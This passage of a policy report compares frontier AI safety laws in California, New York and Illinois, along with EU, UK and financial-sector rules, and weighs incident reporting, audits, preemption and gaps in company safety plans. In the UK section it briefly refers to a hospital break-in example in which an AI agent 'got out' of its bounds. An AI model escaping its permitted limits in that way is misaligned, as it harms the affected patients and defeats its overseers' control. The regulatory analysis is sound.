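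The cost argument could become stronger as more companies reach the computing threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. But many of these models will come from the same few companies, and small developers under the revenue limit will still avoid most of the work.

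### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI wants states to reduce the duplication by passing laws that mirror each other until they amount to a national standard, which Congress can then build on. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls this "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He wants the laws to have three core elements: published safety plans and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. He warns against adding much else, and argues that states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI has lobbied for similar laws state by state.

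MultiState finds nearly identical definitions and requirements in the three state laws, and this similarity saves companies work. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* calls New York's quick alignment with California an example of the "Sacramento Effect".

But states that copy a law also copy its weaknesses. All three states use the definition of an incident that, in the view of California's emergency office, did not cover the Hugging Face attack. New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90% as it moved towards California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The limits had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. CSIS suggests that California's law may have had a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved quickly towards a mild version once one existed.

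Lehane's own list shows the value of departing from the model. Independent audits, which OpenAI praised, are on the list only because Illinois required them when California and New York had not.

Anthropic prefers that each state go further than the last, according to Terms.Law (2026). After backing the Illinois audit, it supported a proposal in Massachusetts that would require leading developers to have independent evaluators assess catastrophic risk. This strategy makes it more likely that some state adds a useful check, but also that companies face many slightly different duties.

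States could get much of the benefit of both approaches by sharing forms and deadlines while trying different checks. For example, a fourth state could accept New York's incident form and focus on inspecting test environments. Lehane is right that most states would struggle to find experts for these inspections. But states would still have work to do, because federal testing is voluntary and federal testers don't check whether a company follows its plan.

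### Deemed-compliance clauses

All three state laws let a company meet an equivalent federal standard instead of state requirements, but they differ in which requirements this covers. California's clause covers only incident reports, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explain. New York's clause is similar, but the company must send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal authorities. The Illinois clause covers the whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires strict outside audits.

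New York's version seems the best designed of the three because the company fills in one form and two authorities read it. If a company chooses the federal route in New York or Illinois and then misses a federal requirement, it also violates state law, so it can't use that route to escape enforcement.

No company can use these clauses yet, because no federal standard meets the conditions. New York and Illinois would accept a regulation or guidance document as well as a statute, so a federal agency might be able to create a qualifying standard without waiting for Congress. The White House accord wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't commit the companies to reporting incidents to the government.

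The state clauses don't recognise European rules either. A separate Illinois bill would treat a developer as meeting one of its duties if it had a similar safety plan and agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, or had a suitable agreement with a federal agency. That would save work for companies that have signed the EU's Code. But Illinois would then depend on the AI Office to notice a breach and share what it knew.

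### A single federal law and the value of a second reviewer

Congress could remove the duplication between states. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, adopts many of the state laws' core duties and would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to CSIS. OpenAI told the government that overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress", National Law Review reports.

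A single law would make it easier for companies to comply and for the public to see who is responsible, but nobody might catch a single regulator's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses a serious flaw in a safety plan 30% of the time. If an equally good, independent reviewer also checks the plan, both miss the flaw only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But if the second reviewer reads the same redacted plan and asks the same questions, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and both could miss a flaw close to 30% of the time.

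Three states that wait for the same narrow set of incident reports mostly duplicate each other's work. The AI Office and an Illinois auditor mostly fill gaps in each other's oversight, because one can test the model and the other can check the company's records. The two US bank regulators sometimes disagreed about whether a bank's living will was good enough, which suggests that the second regulator wasn't just repeating the first one's work.

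A federal law could replace three incident forms with one without weakening oversight much. It would weaken oversight more if it ended the Illinois audit without replacing it, or stopped state attorneys general from suing when a federal agency was unwilling to act.

### What company plans add to a national strategy

The US strategy aims to put the government "at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models", but this aim is too general to guide a decision about whether to release a model. CSIS notes that few details have emerged about how the government will carry it out.

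A company's plan can be specific enough to check. Testers can measure whether a model meets Google's tenfold cost threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each Risk Report, so an investigator would know whom to question. Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and anyone can see whether one is late.

How much a company's safety plan adds to a government's strategy depends on the plan. CSIS cites a SaferAI rating in which the best company scored 34% for risk management. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 finding that three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. Some of these plans have changed since, but a government can't assume that every company has filled in the details missing from the government's own strategy.

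A company's most important decision may also have little to do with its plan. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of vetted organisations, because the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS points out that this was consistent with the Seoul commitments and that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do it. But Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company seems to have relied mostly on its own judgement, and a national strategy can't depend on another company making the same choice.

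### What company plans leave out

State laws require plans to address only very large harms. If an AI agent disabled a city's emergency phone line and 20 people died, the incident would not meet the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so it would count only if it also caused over $1 billion in damage. The EU would want a report on a single death, but the risk tiers in a company's plan still concern large-scale harm. Other laws will usually cover fraud, bad medical advice and most break-ins.

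A small developer may have no plan at all. CSIS reports that an early version of New York's bill covered distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs) that cost at least $5 million to train. Legislators wanted to cover models like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million, but they later dropped the provision. The EU can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold. California considered a weaker version, in which the Attorney General would report on dangerous smaller developers and the Legislature would decide whether to cover them, but left it out of the final law.

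The plans also do little for victims abroad. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it, and the state laws would not have required it to warn the Australian government at all. Illinois may pass incident reports to its legislature, governor and state agencies and to the US federal government, but foreign governments aren't on the list. New York may share them with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments. Only the state can sue a developer under either Act, though victims keep any rights they have under other laws.

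Another gap is that each company decides what risk from its own models is acceptable, but the risks add up across companies. If five companies each accepted a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 4.9% a year (1 − 0.99^5), even though every company had followed its plan and none had chosen that total. Models from different developers can also be more dangerous in combination, even if each developer has tested its own model honestly and found that it stays below the threshold. For instance, an attacker could use one model to find a vulnerability and another to write the code that exploits it.

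The AI Office is better placed than any company to see these combined risks because it receives several companies' plans and forecasts. If companies state the risks they accept in comparable terms, the Office could add them up and ask whether Europeans would accept the total.

No plan can remove the pressure to keep up with competitors, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans both allow the company to do less if a rival does less.

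### The United Kingdom's sector regulators

The United Kingdom relies on existing regulators and has no frontier AI law. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority deals with AI in financial services, and the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but developers give it access voluntarily.

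This approach covers much of what safety plans leave out. A financial regulator can act when an AI system gives 200 customers bad advice, regardless of the developer's revenue or how much computing power it used. There is also little duplicate reporting about models, because there are no frontier AI reports to duplicate.

But the duties fall mostly on the organisations that use AI. If the hospitals in the earlier example were in Britain and the break-in put patients' personal data at risk, they would normally have to tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours. The police could investigate the break-in. No frontier AI law would require the developer to explain how its agent got out, although the developer would know far more about that than the hospitals would. Australia began with much the same approach, then proposed duties for developers.

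### Financial rules on technology suppliers

Financial regulators already have to deal with banks' dependence on a few technology companies. Since 1 January 2025, the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators have had rules for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The rules apply only to suppliers the Treasury designates. A designated supplier must test how well its services would survive a disruption, report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected firms, and assess its own compliance every year. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

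The EU has similar rules in its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors designated 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks can buy access to models through a cloud company, so financial supervisors may be able to inspect the company that delivers a model but not the one that trained it.

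A financial supervisor mainly wants to know whether an AI service that a bank uses will keep running and whether the bank could replace it. A developer's safety plan is supposed to make the developer restrict or withdraw a model when it becomes too dangerous. Withdrawing or restricting a model could therefore be a success for the AI regulator and a serious problem for the bank's regulator.

### Whether a bank's regulator can use a safety plan

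A bank's regulator can use some of a developer's safety plan. The cybersecurity sections help it judge how well the developer protects its systems, and the cyber threshold gives an idea of what attackers may soon be able to do to banks. The plan may also show who handles incidents. Companies that buy AI may start checking these things themselves. In *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, Falcon Rappaport & Berkman expects businesses outside the Act's direct scope to feel its effects through the checks they run on suppliers.

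The plan won't cover most of a bank regulator's other questions, such as how often the model gives wrong answers about a loan, how long an outage might last, or whether an update will change how the model treats customers. None of these would normally count as a catastrophic risk. The published plan may also be redacted, and it is unclear whether the AI Office could give a bank regulator the full text.

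A bank supervisor would probably learn the most by asking what would make the developer withdraw the model and how much notice customers would get. Suppose a bank uses a model to detect fraud, and new tests show that it can also help people make a biological weapon. Under the EU's Code, the developer might have to restrict or withdraw the model, even though it still detects fraud well. A bank that had read the developer's safety plan would know this could happen and could keep a second system ready. If 30 banks used the same model, the supervisor would need to know whether they all planned to switch to the same replacement.

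New York could make this connection more easily than most governments, because DIGIT is part of the department that supervises banks and insurers. Alston & Bird notes that the department can now also oversee large AI developers outside finance. If DIGIT learned that a developer was close to withdrawing a model, it could ask the department's bank examiners which banks depended on it, within the Act's limits on confidential reports. In California, developers send their reports to the disaster response office, which doesn't supervise banks.
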